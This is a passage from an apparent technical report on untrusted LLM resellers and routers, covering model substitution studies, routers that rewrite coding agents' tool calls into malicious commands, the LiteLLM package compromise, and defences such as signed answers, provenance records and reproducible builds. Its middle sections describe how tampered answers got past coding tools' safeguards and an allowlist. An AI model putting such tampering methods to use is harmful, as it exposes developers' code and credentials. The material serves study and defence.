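Customers of closed models have more reason to worry about substitution, because the reseller cannot download the weights and must either buy access or serve something else. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied resellers that offer well-known models in countries where the official services are unavailable, without documenting where their access comes from. The researchers started with 2,113 conference papers that had public code. Of these, 92 used a model over a network, and 21 of the 92 used a reseller's address. Searching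 GitHub for those addresses eventually led them to 17 resellers and 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 have since closed.

The researchers audited three popular resellers between September and December 2025, testing eight models at each. They used fingerprinting, which compares each endpoint's answers with profiles of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (46%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but unusually poorly. At two resellers, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of them charged OpenAI's full price for it.

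Four of the 11 endpoints that failed matched a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. These would still be substitutions, but saving money is a less obvious motive for them. The GLM-4-9B matches are also doubtful. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the two supposed GPT-5 endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5, while Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, solved about 3%. Either the fingerprint match was wrong, or the resellers used a stronger model for at least some requests. In a controlled trial with known models, the fingerprinting method wrongly flagged genuine endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions, but that trial covered only three model pairs.

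The study's largest fall in accuracy occurred where fingerprinting found no substitution. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly on MedQA, a medical exam, through the official service, but only about 37% through three resellers whose endpoints all matched the model's fingerprint. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The three resellers' accuracies were within a percentage point of one another, which suggests a shared cause, perhaps a common supplier or the same faulty software. Eleven of the 17 resellers use software from a single open-source family. If Zhang and colleagues are right, customers were getting the promised model in a much worse configuration, which a test of identity alone would not have detected.

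Zhang and colleagues distinguish three conclusions that a reader could easily run together:

- A difference in accuracy, speed or safety shows that an endpoint does not reproduce the official service. It does not identify the cause or the model.
- A match with a specific other model is evidence of substitution, though not proof, because fingerprinting is probabilistic.
- Intent is a further matter. The authors write of a "deceptive model claim" when a seller advertises one model and the fingerprint matches another, but they say that this does not establish what the operator meant to do.

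An operator could, for example, have bought access from a wholesaler in good faith and passed on whatever the wholesaler supplied. The authors also limit their findings on identity to the three resellers they audited, so the 45.83% is not an estimate for the other 14. It applies even less to services like OpenRouter, which they excluded because it discloses its routing.

### Later tests and repeat visits

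Other groups found similar problems with different methods. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, sent 55 questions five times each to models at ten commercial gateways (routers). A classifier trained on official answers recognized 97% of the responses from the real GPT-5. At the nine gateways that sold GPT-5, it recognized between 13% and 97% of the responses, with four gateways at 92% or more.

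Lin and colleagues also held 25-turn conversations in which they stated a preference early on, changed it, and asked about it at the end. The official GPT-4o recalled the details in all five runs. The model served by the worst gateway recalled them in one or two of five runs at the last two checks, possibly because the gateway had dropped part of the conversation or switched to a weaker model. In a long coding session, the same fault could make the model miss an early instruction to sanitize every uploaded file's name. Two gateways also charged more than their published prices implied, one of them by 63%.

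In a smaller test on six platforms, *KBF* (2026) flagged 7 of 28 endpoints as inconsistent with their reference. Most of the flagged endpoints were for premium closed models. The method compares models' recall of obscure facts. It had produced no false alarms in 16 controlled comparisons, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate well above zero.

In the most recent study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which were current in autumn 2026. They bought access through 20 relays, services that forward requests as routers do, and asked each relay factual questions that the official models answer correctly and cheaper ones tend to miss. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave answers that differed measurably from the official ones for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that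 charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and loss of accuracy across their 24 endpoints, but neither sample is large enough to settle whether paying more helps.

Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, and seven had gained or lost a flag. These changes may have come from the relays or from chance in the test. Either way, a developer who tests a relay before signing up can't rely on the result a few weeks later.

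For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. At one relay, the researchers confirmed from the account balance that customers paid for the surplus. The relays may have inflated the counts or put their own text in front of the customer's request, and the researchers could not tell which. In English, 4,200 tokens is roughly 3,000 words, enough for long hidden instructions that could change how a model writes code. The researchers note that extra text may be part of the service if the relay discloses it.

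In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao (2026) compared answers from 16 models and found that overriding a model's configuration could make it fail an identity test even though the model had not changed. A relay that adds a system prompt might therefore fail such a test while serving the model it advertises.

### Routers that rewrite tool calls

Studies of model identity would miss a router that forwards requests to the advertised model but changes the code in the answer. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for this kind of tampering. They bought access to 28 routers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops built with Shopify, and collected 400 free routers from public communities. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, describes the procedure. The researchers opened an account at each router and ran a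 coding agent on realistic tasks in an isolated environment. The agent carried out every tool call it received while monitoring software recorded what happened. The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it had rewritten a tool call into a command or software package under an attacker's control.

Nine routers met this definition, one paid and eight free. Two of them tampered only under certain conditions, so a short trial could have missed the tampering, and the researchers' tests may also have missed other routers whose conditions they never met. The researchers also sent cloud credentials that they owned and monitored through the routers, and someone later used credentials sent through 17 of the free ones. One free router emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet. The summary in OECD's *Malicious AI Routers Enable Cryptocurrency and Credential Theft* (2026) refers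 to "real cryptocurrency theft", which is accurate but could mislead, since the wallet belonged to the researchers and held less than $50.

Nine in 428 is about 2%, but the sample covers only part of the market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, two open-source templates accounted for much of the free group, and the study left out enterprise and invitation-only services. It also counted routers rather than requests, so the figure is a poor guide to how much code attackers alter. The study included too few paid routers to show whether they are safer. One of the 28 was malicious, so the true rate for similar paid services could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 18%.

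Wu and colleagues found no confirmed injected content in 3,332 responses from their 20 relays. This is consistent with the earlier study, because if 2% of relays tampered with answers, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 65% of the time. They also sent simple, separate requests and never carried out the returned commands, so tampering aimed at long agent sessions might not have appeared. However, four relays returned tool calls after the request had explicitly disabled them, though none did so in the second round.

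Developers may not know which routers handle their code, because one router can buy its access from another. To study this, Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoy relays and waited for others to find them. Strangers built the decoys into working services, which then carried about two billion tokens of other people's traffic. That traffic included 440 sessions of OpenAI's Codex and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the user had let Codex run tool calls without asking. The researchers could have altered commands in any of them, and the developers, who had chosen only the first router in the chain, could not have seen where the change came from.

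### Whether coding tools notice altered answers

Fu and colleagues tested what happens on the developer's machine when a router tampers with the model's answer. They recorded coding sessions on three real software problems and replayed them through their own router, which inserted one harmful tool call into each run. The recording kept everything else fixed, so they could attribute any difference to the altered answer. They wrote 400 harmful calls by hand, covering malicious commands, faulty code, theft of private data and compromised software packages, and tried each on all three problems.

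The built-in safeguards of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode stopped none of the altered answers, either in settings that approve everything or in the more restrictive settings the researchers tried. Some of the tools can ask a model to review an action before it runs, but they sent the review request through the same untrusted router. The researchers did not test settings in which a person approves each step.

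In a separate comparison of four models, tampering lowered task completion rates by 1 to 7 percentage points. A developer who judged the router by task completion would probably not have noticed the tampering.

The researchers then added two defenses to Claude Code. An allowlist, which permits only approved web domains and software packages, stopped 31% to 44% of the harmful calls, depending on how the router had altered the answer. A separate model that reviewed each action over a direct connection to its provider stopped 39% to 64%. Both defenses also blocked harmless actions, which made up 30% to 44% of what the allowlist blocked and 9% to 53% of what the reviewing models blocked.

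Liu and colleagues had reported a much better result for a similar allowlist, which blocked every harmful sample in their trial and only 1% of harmless commands. Their samples all involved unapproved domains or packages, which an allowlist checks for, but many of those in the later experiment did not. For example, an upload handler that saves a file under an unchecked name contacts no suspicious domain and installs nothing, so an allowlist would let it through. Even in the earlier trial, an attacker who knew about the allowlist got past it every time. Both groups concluded that the client cannot solve the problem alone and that providers need to protect their answers, for instance by signing them (see the next section).

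The percentages for the added defenses are rough because each combination of problem and harmful call ran only once per configuration, and hand-written attacks may be easier or harder to stop than real ones. The complete failure of the built-in safeguards is more convincing because it happened in all four tools.

### The LiteLLM compromise

People who run a router themselves avoid an unknown operator, but the router's software can still be malicious. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, the open-source router mentioned earlier, on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. LiteLLM is downloaded more than 95 million times a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. The malicious versions stole passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. NHS England Digital warned that the code ran whenever an affected machine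 started Python, even if nobody used LiteLLM.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran automatically. They explain that the build system fetched Trivy without specifying a version, and so ran a compromised copy that could read LiteLLM's release credentials, which were stored in the same system. The attackers used the stolen credentials to publish their own packages. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* gives a different cause, dependency confusion, in which a build system fetches an attacker's package in place of the intended one. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) supports LiteLLM's account.

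The accounts also differ on how long the packages were available. Dholakia and Jaff say PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. NHS England Digital gives an upload time of 10:39 UTC and a quarantine time of 13:38, almost three hours later. The longer period is the safer assumption for a company checking whether it installed a bad version.

LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main source repository. The attackers had changed only the published packages, so reviewing the repository's code would not have revealed the attack. LiteLLM, PyPI and NHS England Digital all describe stolen credentials rather than altered model answers, though malicious code inside a router could also have changed the answers.

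LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists hashes for the releases the company had checked, so that users could compare their copies. On March 30 the company released a clean version from a rebuilt system that separates security scans from publishing. Crosley reports that on October 1 a public database of Python vulnerabilities added eleven entries for LiteLLM, most of which had been public elsewhere since June. The most serious vulnerability for a company running its own router let any logged-in user make LiteLLM send that company's provider keys to an outside address. LiteLLM had been releasing fixes since August 9, but companies that had not updated remained exposed.

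## Signatures and provenance records

After the March 2026 compromise, LiteLLM users could compare their copies with a list of hashes the company had published. But an attacker who can replace a package may also be able to replace the list. A digital signature avoids this by tying the hash to a private key. A provenance record adds a signed account of where a file came from and how it was built. Software companies have relied on both for years, and several groups now want to extend them to code written by hosted models.

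### Signing a package

When the company in the running example releases its application, it signs the package's hash with its private key, and the user's installer checks that signature against the downloaded file. A valid signature shows the company's approval only if nobody else could use the key, and even then the company may not have known what it was signing. In the SolarWinds attack, which became public in December 2020, attackers put malicious code into updates for Orion, a network management product, before SolarWinds signed them, so the updates had valid signatures. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) reports that roughly 18,000 organizations downloaded them.

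Long-lived keys are also a burden to guard, since a stolen key works until its owner notices and revokes it. Sigstore, a free signing service used mainly for open-source software, replaces them with keys that last minutes. The developer's software creates a new pair of keys for each signing, and the developer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account. Sigstore checks the login and issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that links the new public key to that account. The software then signs the package, sends the hash, signature and certificate to a public log, and deletes the private key so that nobody can steal it from the developer's laptop later.

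To check the package, a user confirms that the signature matches it, that the certificate names the expected account, and that the log entry dates from those ten minutes. The log is append-only, and its current hash depends on every earlier entry, so its operator can't remove one undetected. A company can monitor the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make. Monitoring reveals misuse only after it happens, and an attacker who takes over the developer's account can still sign.

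### The record for the upload handler

A signature on a package does not show how the company made it, but the in-toto framework provides a standard format for claims about how software is made. An in-toto statement is held in a signed envelope and has a subject, which lists the files concerned and their hashes; a predicate type, which identifies the kind of claim; and a predicate, which contains the claim itself.

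SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, defines a predicate for builds. Enyedi lists its contents as the identity of the builder, the build instructions and their parameters, the environment, and the hashes of the dependencies. For the company's release, the record might contain these entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | `uploads-2.3.0.tar.gz` and its SHA-256 hash |
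| Predicate type | SLSA build provenance |
| Source | The company's repository, at the commit that contains the handler |
| Builder | The build service the company rents |
| Instructions | A workflow file in the same commit |
| Dependencies | Werkzeug, the library that supplies `secure_filename`, and others, each with a hash |

SLSA grades builds by how hard it would be to fake their provenance records. At Build Level 1, a record exists, but a developer could have written it by hand. At Level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and prevents the build steps from accessing its signing key.

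The LiteLLM attack, in which a compromised build step read the release credentials, shows why the isolation matters. Those credentials alone would not have let the attackers produce a Level 3 record naming LiteLLM's build service. They would also have had to make that service build their code. This protects users only if the installer requires the record.

Suppose that the company reaches Level 3 and the user's installer requires a valid provenance record. The router replaces the model's call to `secure_filename` with the visitor's raw file name, and an hour later the developer commits the altered line. The build service packages the committed code faithfully and records all of this correctly. The installer accepts the package because its hash is in the record's subject, the signature belongs to the expected build service, and the source is the company's own repository. The record would be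 just as valid if the model had written the unsafe line itself, or if the handler had been safe, because it has no field for what the handler was supposed to do.

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, turns this limit into a rule. Each source of evidence gets a list of the properties it is able to establish, and someone other than the source draws up that list. For an item of evidence *e*:

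trusted(*e*) = claimed(*e*) ∩ able(source of *e*)

The symbol ∩ keeps only the properties on both lists. A company may rely on a claim only if the passing items together establish every property the claim requires, and no item contradicts it. Suppose the release requires that the package came from a particular commit and that uploads cannot leave their folder. The SLSA record can establish the first property. If someone adds the word "secure" to the record, the rule discards it, because build services cannot establish security. A test that uploads a file named `../../app/settings.py` and checks where it lands could help establish the second property. Koch also requires evidence to match the exact version, so a test passed on yesterday's commit does not count for today's. Koch has tested that the reference software follows these rules, but reports no evidence that the rules make real releases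 safer.

### Records that name the AI

None of the records described so far shows that a model wrote the handler. Some coding tools add a line to the commit message that names the model as a co-author. Git's commit hash covers the message, so nobody can change this label later without changing the hash. But the label is ordinary text, which a developer can delete before committing or add to handwritten code. The tool that adds it can record only the model it requested, not confirm which model responded.

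A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the parts in a product. Companies use it to find out which of their products contain a library with a newly discovered flaw. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also list AI models and datasets. This is useful for a product that runs a model, but a model that only wrote some of the product's code isn't part of the product, just as the developer's text editor isn't. Koch describes an inventory tool that marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved, so readers can judge how much to trust it. An outside tool probably couldn't give a closed model on a provider's servers a better mark than "declared".

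Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose recording the coding session itself. Both work at JFrog, which sells software for storing and governing packages, and the logs in their examples are stored in JFrog's own product. They argue that a bill of materials lists only what is in the result, while an investigator would want to know which session introduced a change, which model and tools took part, and whether a person reviewed it.

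In one design, a collector attached to the harness records each prompt, tool call, result and reply. The agent's tools cannot reach the collector or its signing key, because an agent that can rewrite its transcript could hide what it did. When the developer commits, the collector stores the session logs and signs an in-toto statement. The statement's subject is the commit, and its predicate lists the hash of every session log that contributed to the commit, along with the harness, tools, accountable owner and result.

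Before the code is merged or deployed, a separate gate looks up the statement for that commit. It checks the signature against a list of authorized signers, fetches the logs, recomputes their hashes, and compares the fields with company policy, such as a list of approved models. If any evidence is missing, the gate blocks the release. Kainan and Hershman point out that GitHub counts a check that reports "skipped" as passed, so the gate has to report a failure when it finds no statement.

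If a company later learned that a plug-in had been adding hidden instructions in April, it could search the logs for sessions that used the plug-in and find the commits they affected, which it could not do from a Git history alone. Kainan and Hershman describe the components but do not report a working installation, so it is unclear how complete such logs would be.

### The model requested, reported and run

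The JFrog log has a field for the model requested and another, called `resolved`, for the "model actually used, if known". Both are optional. The harness knows which model it asked for. It learns which model answered only from a name in the response, and a collector that watches the traffic sees the same name. So `resolved` really holds the model reported, which may differ from the model that ran:

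| Case | Requested | Reported | Ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias, honest provider | `claude-sonnet-4-5` | A dated snapshot | The same snapshot |
| OpenAI's rerouting in February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI |
| Reseller hiding a substitution | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Something cheaper |

A signed session record would capture the difference in the first two cases. In the reseller's case, it would preserve a false model name. The collector would copy "GPT-5" from the response without verifying it, sign it, and store it where nobody could alter it. A policy check for approved models would then pass.

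Kainan and Hershman write that a valid signature shows that a configured signer produced the payload, but not that the claims are true or that the signer included every relevant fact. Their invented sample log unintentionally illustrates this with its placeholder values. It describes a session on April 8, 2026, but names a model snapshot dated July 1 of that year, and it gives the SHA-256 value of an empty file as the hash of the finished source file. If a real system had signed this log, the signature would have verified despite these errors.

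Omissions are harder to notice than false entries. Suppose a developer uses three sessions to write the upload handler, and one of them runs in a coding tool without the collector. The statement for the commit lists two logs. Both hashes match and the signature is valid, so the gate cannot detect that a third log is missing. The signed envelope also does not prevent deletion. Someone who controls the storage can remove an inconvenient statement, though a strict gate would then block the release.

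The log format offers a partial remedy, because it can record a file's hash before and after each edit. If the file's hash at the end of one session differs from its hash at the start of the next, something outside the record changed it. Comparing the last recorded hash with the committed file's hash would also expose a malicious editor extension that altered the file after the final session. It would not expose changes made by the router, because the router alters the tool call before the collector receives it, so the log and the file agree.

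### Signing the model's answer

To close that gap, the provider would have to sign the answer before it reaches the router. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes in detail how this could work with providers' existing request formats.

The client asks for a signed answer by adding a field to its request. The field can contain a nonce, a random value used only once, and can mark the signature as required. If the signature is required, a service that cannot sign must return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

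The provider hashes the request it received:

*r* = SHA-256(tag ‖ request)

The symbol ‖ means joining the pieces end to end, and the tag is a fixed label that stops anyone from passing off a request hash as another kind of hash. Software often reorders a request's fields or changes its spacing without changing its meaning, so AEX first puts the request into a standard form. The client chooses whether the hash covers the whole request, all but certain named fields, or only certain named fields. The last option also records which of the named fields were absent, so the hashes would differ if the developer left out the temperature and a router added one.

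The provider hashes the answer in the same way, including any tool calls, and signs the two hashes together. The client recomputes both hashes from the request it sent and the answer it received. If the router has replaced `secure_filename` in the tool call, the answer's hash no longer matches and the client reports tampering. If the router changed the developer's request, *r* would not match. The nonce helps against replay, where someone returns an old signed answer to a new request. It also protects privacy, because without it an outsider who saw the hash of a short request could guess the text by hashing likely candidates.

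Most coding tools receive an answer in pieces while the model is still writing. Signing each piece separately would not reveal a missing one, so AEX links them in a chain:

*H*ᵢ = SHA-256(tag ‖ *i* ‖ pieceᵢ)

chain₀ = SHA-256(tag ‖ *r* ‖ *e*)

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*ᵢ)

Here *e* is the hash of the request after any permitted rewriting, or *r* if there was none. The provider signs the last value in the chain. In a toy version without SHA-256, each step multiplies the previous value by 3, adds the new piece's hash, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. Starting from 7, pieces with hashes 12, 40 and 5 give 33, then 38, then 18, and the provider signs 18. If a router changes the middle piece so that its hash is 41, the chain ends at 21. If it swaps the first two pieces, the chain ends at 85, and if it drops the last piece, the chain ends at 38. A missing piece can matter in code, since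 the last lines of an upload handler might be the ones that reject executable files.

The final signature arrives only after the last piece of an answer, so a coding tool that runs each command as soon as it is complete would run it before verifying it. The provider can also sign checkpoints along the way. The tool can then wait for the next checkpoint, rather than the end of the answer, before running a command, and the client can tell which part of an interrupted answer is genuine.

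### Permitted rewriting

Honest routers also change messages when they add default settings, translate between formats or remove sensitive data. AEX handles this with signed receipts. A router that adds an instruction to a request, for example, signs a receipt containing the request's hash before and after the change. The receipts must form an unbroken chain from the request the developer sent to the one the model received, and the client must trust every router that signed one.

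With receipts for answers, the provider signs the hash of its original answer, and each router that changes the answer signs a receipt linking the old hash to the new one. The client can see who made changes but may never see the original text. Guan notes that a receipt does not show that a change was correct or minimal. So if the developer has set the client to accept a particular router's rewrites, that router can replace `secure_filename`, sign a receipt for the change and pass every check. For code, it is safer to accept no rewritten answers.

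*VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter approach. The provider signs a certificate that covers a request number, the model's name, the request it received and the answer, and the router must pass the answer on unchanged. The router may add text to the request, but it must prove that it kept the developer's messages intact and took the added text from a collection that an auditor has approved. The proof is cryptographic and keeps the added text secret (a later section explains such proofs), so the customer no longer has to trust the router's account of its own changes.

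Signing and checking take very little time. Yao and colleagues measured an average of 3.84 milliseconds for their certificates. Guan's prototype checked an ordinary answer in about half a millisecond, and verification succeeded in all 100 timed runs. The prototype ran on one machine with a simulator in place of the model, so it shows that the design can be built but not much about how it would work across real routers and providers.

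Guan also notes that a valid AEX signature does not prove that the answer is correct, that the provider used the weights it named, or that it added no hidden instructions, retrieved documents or filters. If the signer is dishonest, the signature proves only that this signer made the statement. Yao and colleagues do claim to establish that the answer came from the named model, but their claim depends on assuming that providers are honest and do not collude with the router. A customer worried about substitution would want to check that assumption.

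### Seals and a public register

A router could remove a signature without the client noticing if the client doesn't expect one. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) borrows a solution from email, where a domain can publish a policy that recipients should distrust unsigned messages. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it carries no IETF endorsement.

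Under the draft, a provider attaches a seal to each answer. The seal is a signature over the provider's identity, the model's name, the time, a random number chosen by the client, the answer, and a hash of the request. A public register lists each provider's keys, addresses and models, and records whether the provider promises to seal every answer. If the provider has made that promise, the client treats an unsealed answer as a failure. The provider also publishes a hash of its keys under its own internet domain, so that someone who took over the register could not insert false keys for that provider.

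Flores explains how this would expose a router that takes payment for an expensive model and calls a cheaper one. If the router removes the seal, the client notices it is missing. The router can't forge a seal without the provider's private key, and if it passes on the genuine one, the client sees the cheaper model's name. The draft therefore lets routers relay sealed answers instead of requiring customers to contact the provider directly. The argument depends on the provider being honest and using precise model names. If a provider registers one name for several variants, the seal shows only that one of them answered.

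The draft requires each provider to specify which parts of a streamed answer the seal covers. Flores supplies two sample specifications for common formats, but both cover only the text addressed to the user and omit tool calls, a gap that matters for coding tools. Under either sample, a router could change the upload handler inside the tool call, leave the model's explanation unchanged, and still deliver a valid seal. A provider could write a specification that includes tool calls, and the seal on an unstreamed answer already covers all of it. AEX covers tool calls in both streamed and unstreamed answers.

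The two designs also differ in what they hash. AEX hashes a standard representation of a message's meaning, while Flores seals the exact bytes of the answer so that two programs can't disagree about what counts as content. Many routers exist largely to translate between providers' formats, and any translation would break a Flores seal. The router would have to deliver the original answer along with the translated one so that the seal could still be checked.

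Under the draft, a mismatch in the request hash produces a warning rather than a rejection, because so many services add text to requests. Checking the hash could still have helped Wu and colleagues explain the extra input tokens that some relays reported. A matching hash would have ruled out added text, though a mismatch would not have proved that text was added, because harmless reformatting also changes the hash.

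### Whether providers sign answers today

In August 2026, Flores knew of no provider that signed its responses. *Sign your outputs*, a blog post from March 2026, made the same observation about the major laboratories and noted that they already had the necessary infrastructure. In *Feature Request*, a user of OpenAI's forum asked OpenAI and Anthropic to sign every reply so that relays could not alter it.

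Claude's responses contain a field called `signature`, but it doesn't protect the generated code. In a sample response from the period of Claude Opus 4.1, in Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the reasoning has a signature but the answer after it doesn't. AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that the field holds the model's reasoning in encrypted form. When the client sends the reasoning back in a later request, the service uses the field to verify that Claude generated it. Customers cannot make that check themselves because Anthropic holds the key, as *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, a personal blog post, points out.

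Some smaller services do use signatures. *AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026), another Internet-Draft, describes signed tool calls that were in production by June 2026. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* documents a signature on every response from the company's EigenAI service. The signature covers a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output, joined with no separators, so it doesn't fix where the prompt ends and the output begins. If the prompt is "Is this handler safe? " and the output is "not safe", the same signature is valid for the prompt "Is this handler safe? not " and the output "safe". The customer knows the real prompt and would not be fooled, but a third party might be. AEX avoids the problem by hashing structured data, and Flores by signing the length of the answer. EigenLabs tells customers that a valid signature proves that the "specific model, prompt, and output are authentic",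 but all it proves about the model is that EigenLabs named it.

Signing adds little overhead, so the obstacle is probably a lack of incentive. A signature protects a provider's reputation when a router serves something worse under the provider's name, but it also gives every customer lasting evidence to use against the provider in a dispute. Routers gain little from passing on signatures that reveal their own changes. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, treats incentives as the central problem. It argues that detecting bad routers is not enough and that a workable defense has to suit users, routers and providers alike. It proposes combining existing techniques in phases, each meant to benefit its adopters immediately. A prototype compatible with LiteLLM improved users' privacy with an acceptable loss of speed. AEX and the Flores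 draft, by contrast, offer customers little until a provider begins to sign.

Other proposals require no change at the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) and *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) propose running the router inside protected hardware, which can attest to the router's software. A later section covers this kind of hardware.

### What a signing provider could still get wrong

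Suppose that a major provider adopted one of these schemes, covered tool calls and signed every answer as it left its servers. The developer's client would then see the following:

| Event | Result of the client's check |
|---|---|
| Router replaces `secure_filename` in the tool call | Signature fails |
| Router sends the request to a cheaper model | Wrong model name, or no valid signature |
| Router adds hidden instructions to the request | Request hash differs |
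| Provider runs a quantized copy under the promised name | Valid |
| Faulty inference software discards the most likely token | Valid |
| The promised model writes the unsafe line | Valid |

Signing would expose the first three events, because they all happen between the signer and the customer. It would have stopped the nine routers that Liu and colleagues caught rewriting tool calls, if the client had refused unsigned answers. It would also improve the session records described above. Today the log can record the model's name only from an unprotected field that any router can fill in. With signing, it could keep the provider's signed statement of the name.

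The remaining events happen before the signature, so the check can mislead even when the provider is honest. The signing software takes the model's name from a configuration file or from another server. If an engineer loads the wrong weights, the software will still sign the name of the intended model. During Anthropic's faults in the summer of 2025, all signatures would have been valid and shown the correct model name.

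A false signature would still leave evidence. If a provider signed "GPT-5" under answers from a small open-weight model, and other tests later exposed the substitution, customers would hold thousands of signed statements that the provider could not easily disown. Flores concedes that the provider would have one way to disown them, which is to report its key as compromised. That report would cancel every signature made with the key, and an outsider could not tell whether the key had really been stolen. Customers who may need the evidence should save a copy of the register on the day they receive the answer.

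To catch a provider that signs an answer with the wrong model's name, a customer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the provider's word. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* proposes using the log-probabilities the model produces. According to the paper, these always lie on a high-dimensional ellipse that differs from model to model, and extracting the ellipse from a production-size model in order to forge it is impractical. However, OpenAI does not return log-probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, so customers can't run this check on it.

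## Reproducible builds

A provenance record is the build service's own description of how it made a package, and an intruder who controls the service can falsify it. Anyone with the source code can check the record by building the package again and comparing the two copies, provided that untampered builds are identical. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, call a build process reproducible if the same versions of the source code and of everything the build depends on always produce bit-for-bit identical files, no matter where the build runs.

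### Exposing a tampered build server

Suppose the developer commits a safe upload handler, but an intruder has taken over the company's build server. The server fetches the right commit, but the intruder's program replaces the call to `secure_filename` with the visitor's raw file name just before the server packages the application. A reviewer of the repository sees the safe handler, and the company signs the package without knowing that the code was changed. The SolarWinds attackers also inserted their code during the build.

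To check the package, a second builder needs the commit, the build commands and the exact version of every library and tool. The Linux distribution Debian keeps the list of versions in a `.buildinfo` file, together with the hashes of the finished packages. The second builder installs the same versions on a machine the intruder can't reach, fetches the same commit and runs the same commands. With invented hashes, the results might look like this:

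| Builder | Source | Package hash begins |
|---|---|---|
| Company's build server | Release commit | 9c41 |
| Second builder | Same commit | 3fa0 |
| Third builder | Same commit | 3fa0 |

Without the third builder, the company would know that the packages differ but not which one is wrong. Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest trusting the hash that more than half of the builders report, so an attacker would have to compromise at least half of them. Engineers can then open both packages in diffoscope, a comparison tool that unpacks archives layer by layer, and find the changed line.

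Outsiders can repeat the build only if they have the source code. A company with a private repository can still have a separate build service, with different administrators, repeat the build before it signs the release.

### Why honest builds differ

Two untampered builds of the same commit often produce different files. An archive such as `uploads-2.3.0.tar.gz` stores each file's modification time, so builds at 10:00 and 10:05 can have different hashes even if the code is identical. Engineers prevent this by giving the build tools a fixed timestamp, usually that of the last change to the source.

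File order can also make builds differ. An operating system may list the files in a folder in any order, so a build script that doesn't sort them can pack `handler.py` before `settings.py` on one machine and after it on another. Some tools also write the name of the build folder into the finished program, use random numbers, or run several processes at once and record the results in the order they arrive. Timestamps are by far the biggest cause of differences between builds, according to Lamb and Zacchiroli.

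A mismatch alone doesn't show whether a timestamp or an attacker caused it. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi (2025), in *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing*, conclude that nobody is justified in trusting software that fails to reproduce. How practical this strict rule is depends on how much software would fail.

### How much software can be rebuilt exactly

In 2021, Lamb and Zacchiroli reported that over 95% of the more than 30,000 packages in Debian's development branch were reproducible. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) reports that independent rebuilds in May 2026 matched 97.2% of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in forky, the next release, and 98.3% of those that run on any processor. In the current release, trixie, they matched 95.6% of PC packages. They matched only 82.7% of trixie's security updates, but that group is small, with 15 failing sources.

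Levsen's figures come from rebuilding the packages that Debian distributes. An older set of tests builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions, such as with the second machine's clock set 18 months ahead. Reproducible Builds, the project behind both efforts, lists 95.4% of forky's PC packages as passing the older tests. These tests are good at finding the causes of variation but can't expose a compromised build server, because neither test build is the file that users download. The project's May 2026 report, Reproducible Builds (2026), calls this distinction essential.

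That same month, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the distribution "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks packages from entering the next release if they are new and fail the rebuild, or if they used to pass and no longer do. Gevers (2026), who wrote the announcement, said in a follow-up message that there would be exceptions. Older packages that have never passed can stay for now.

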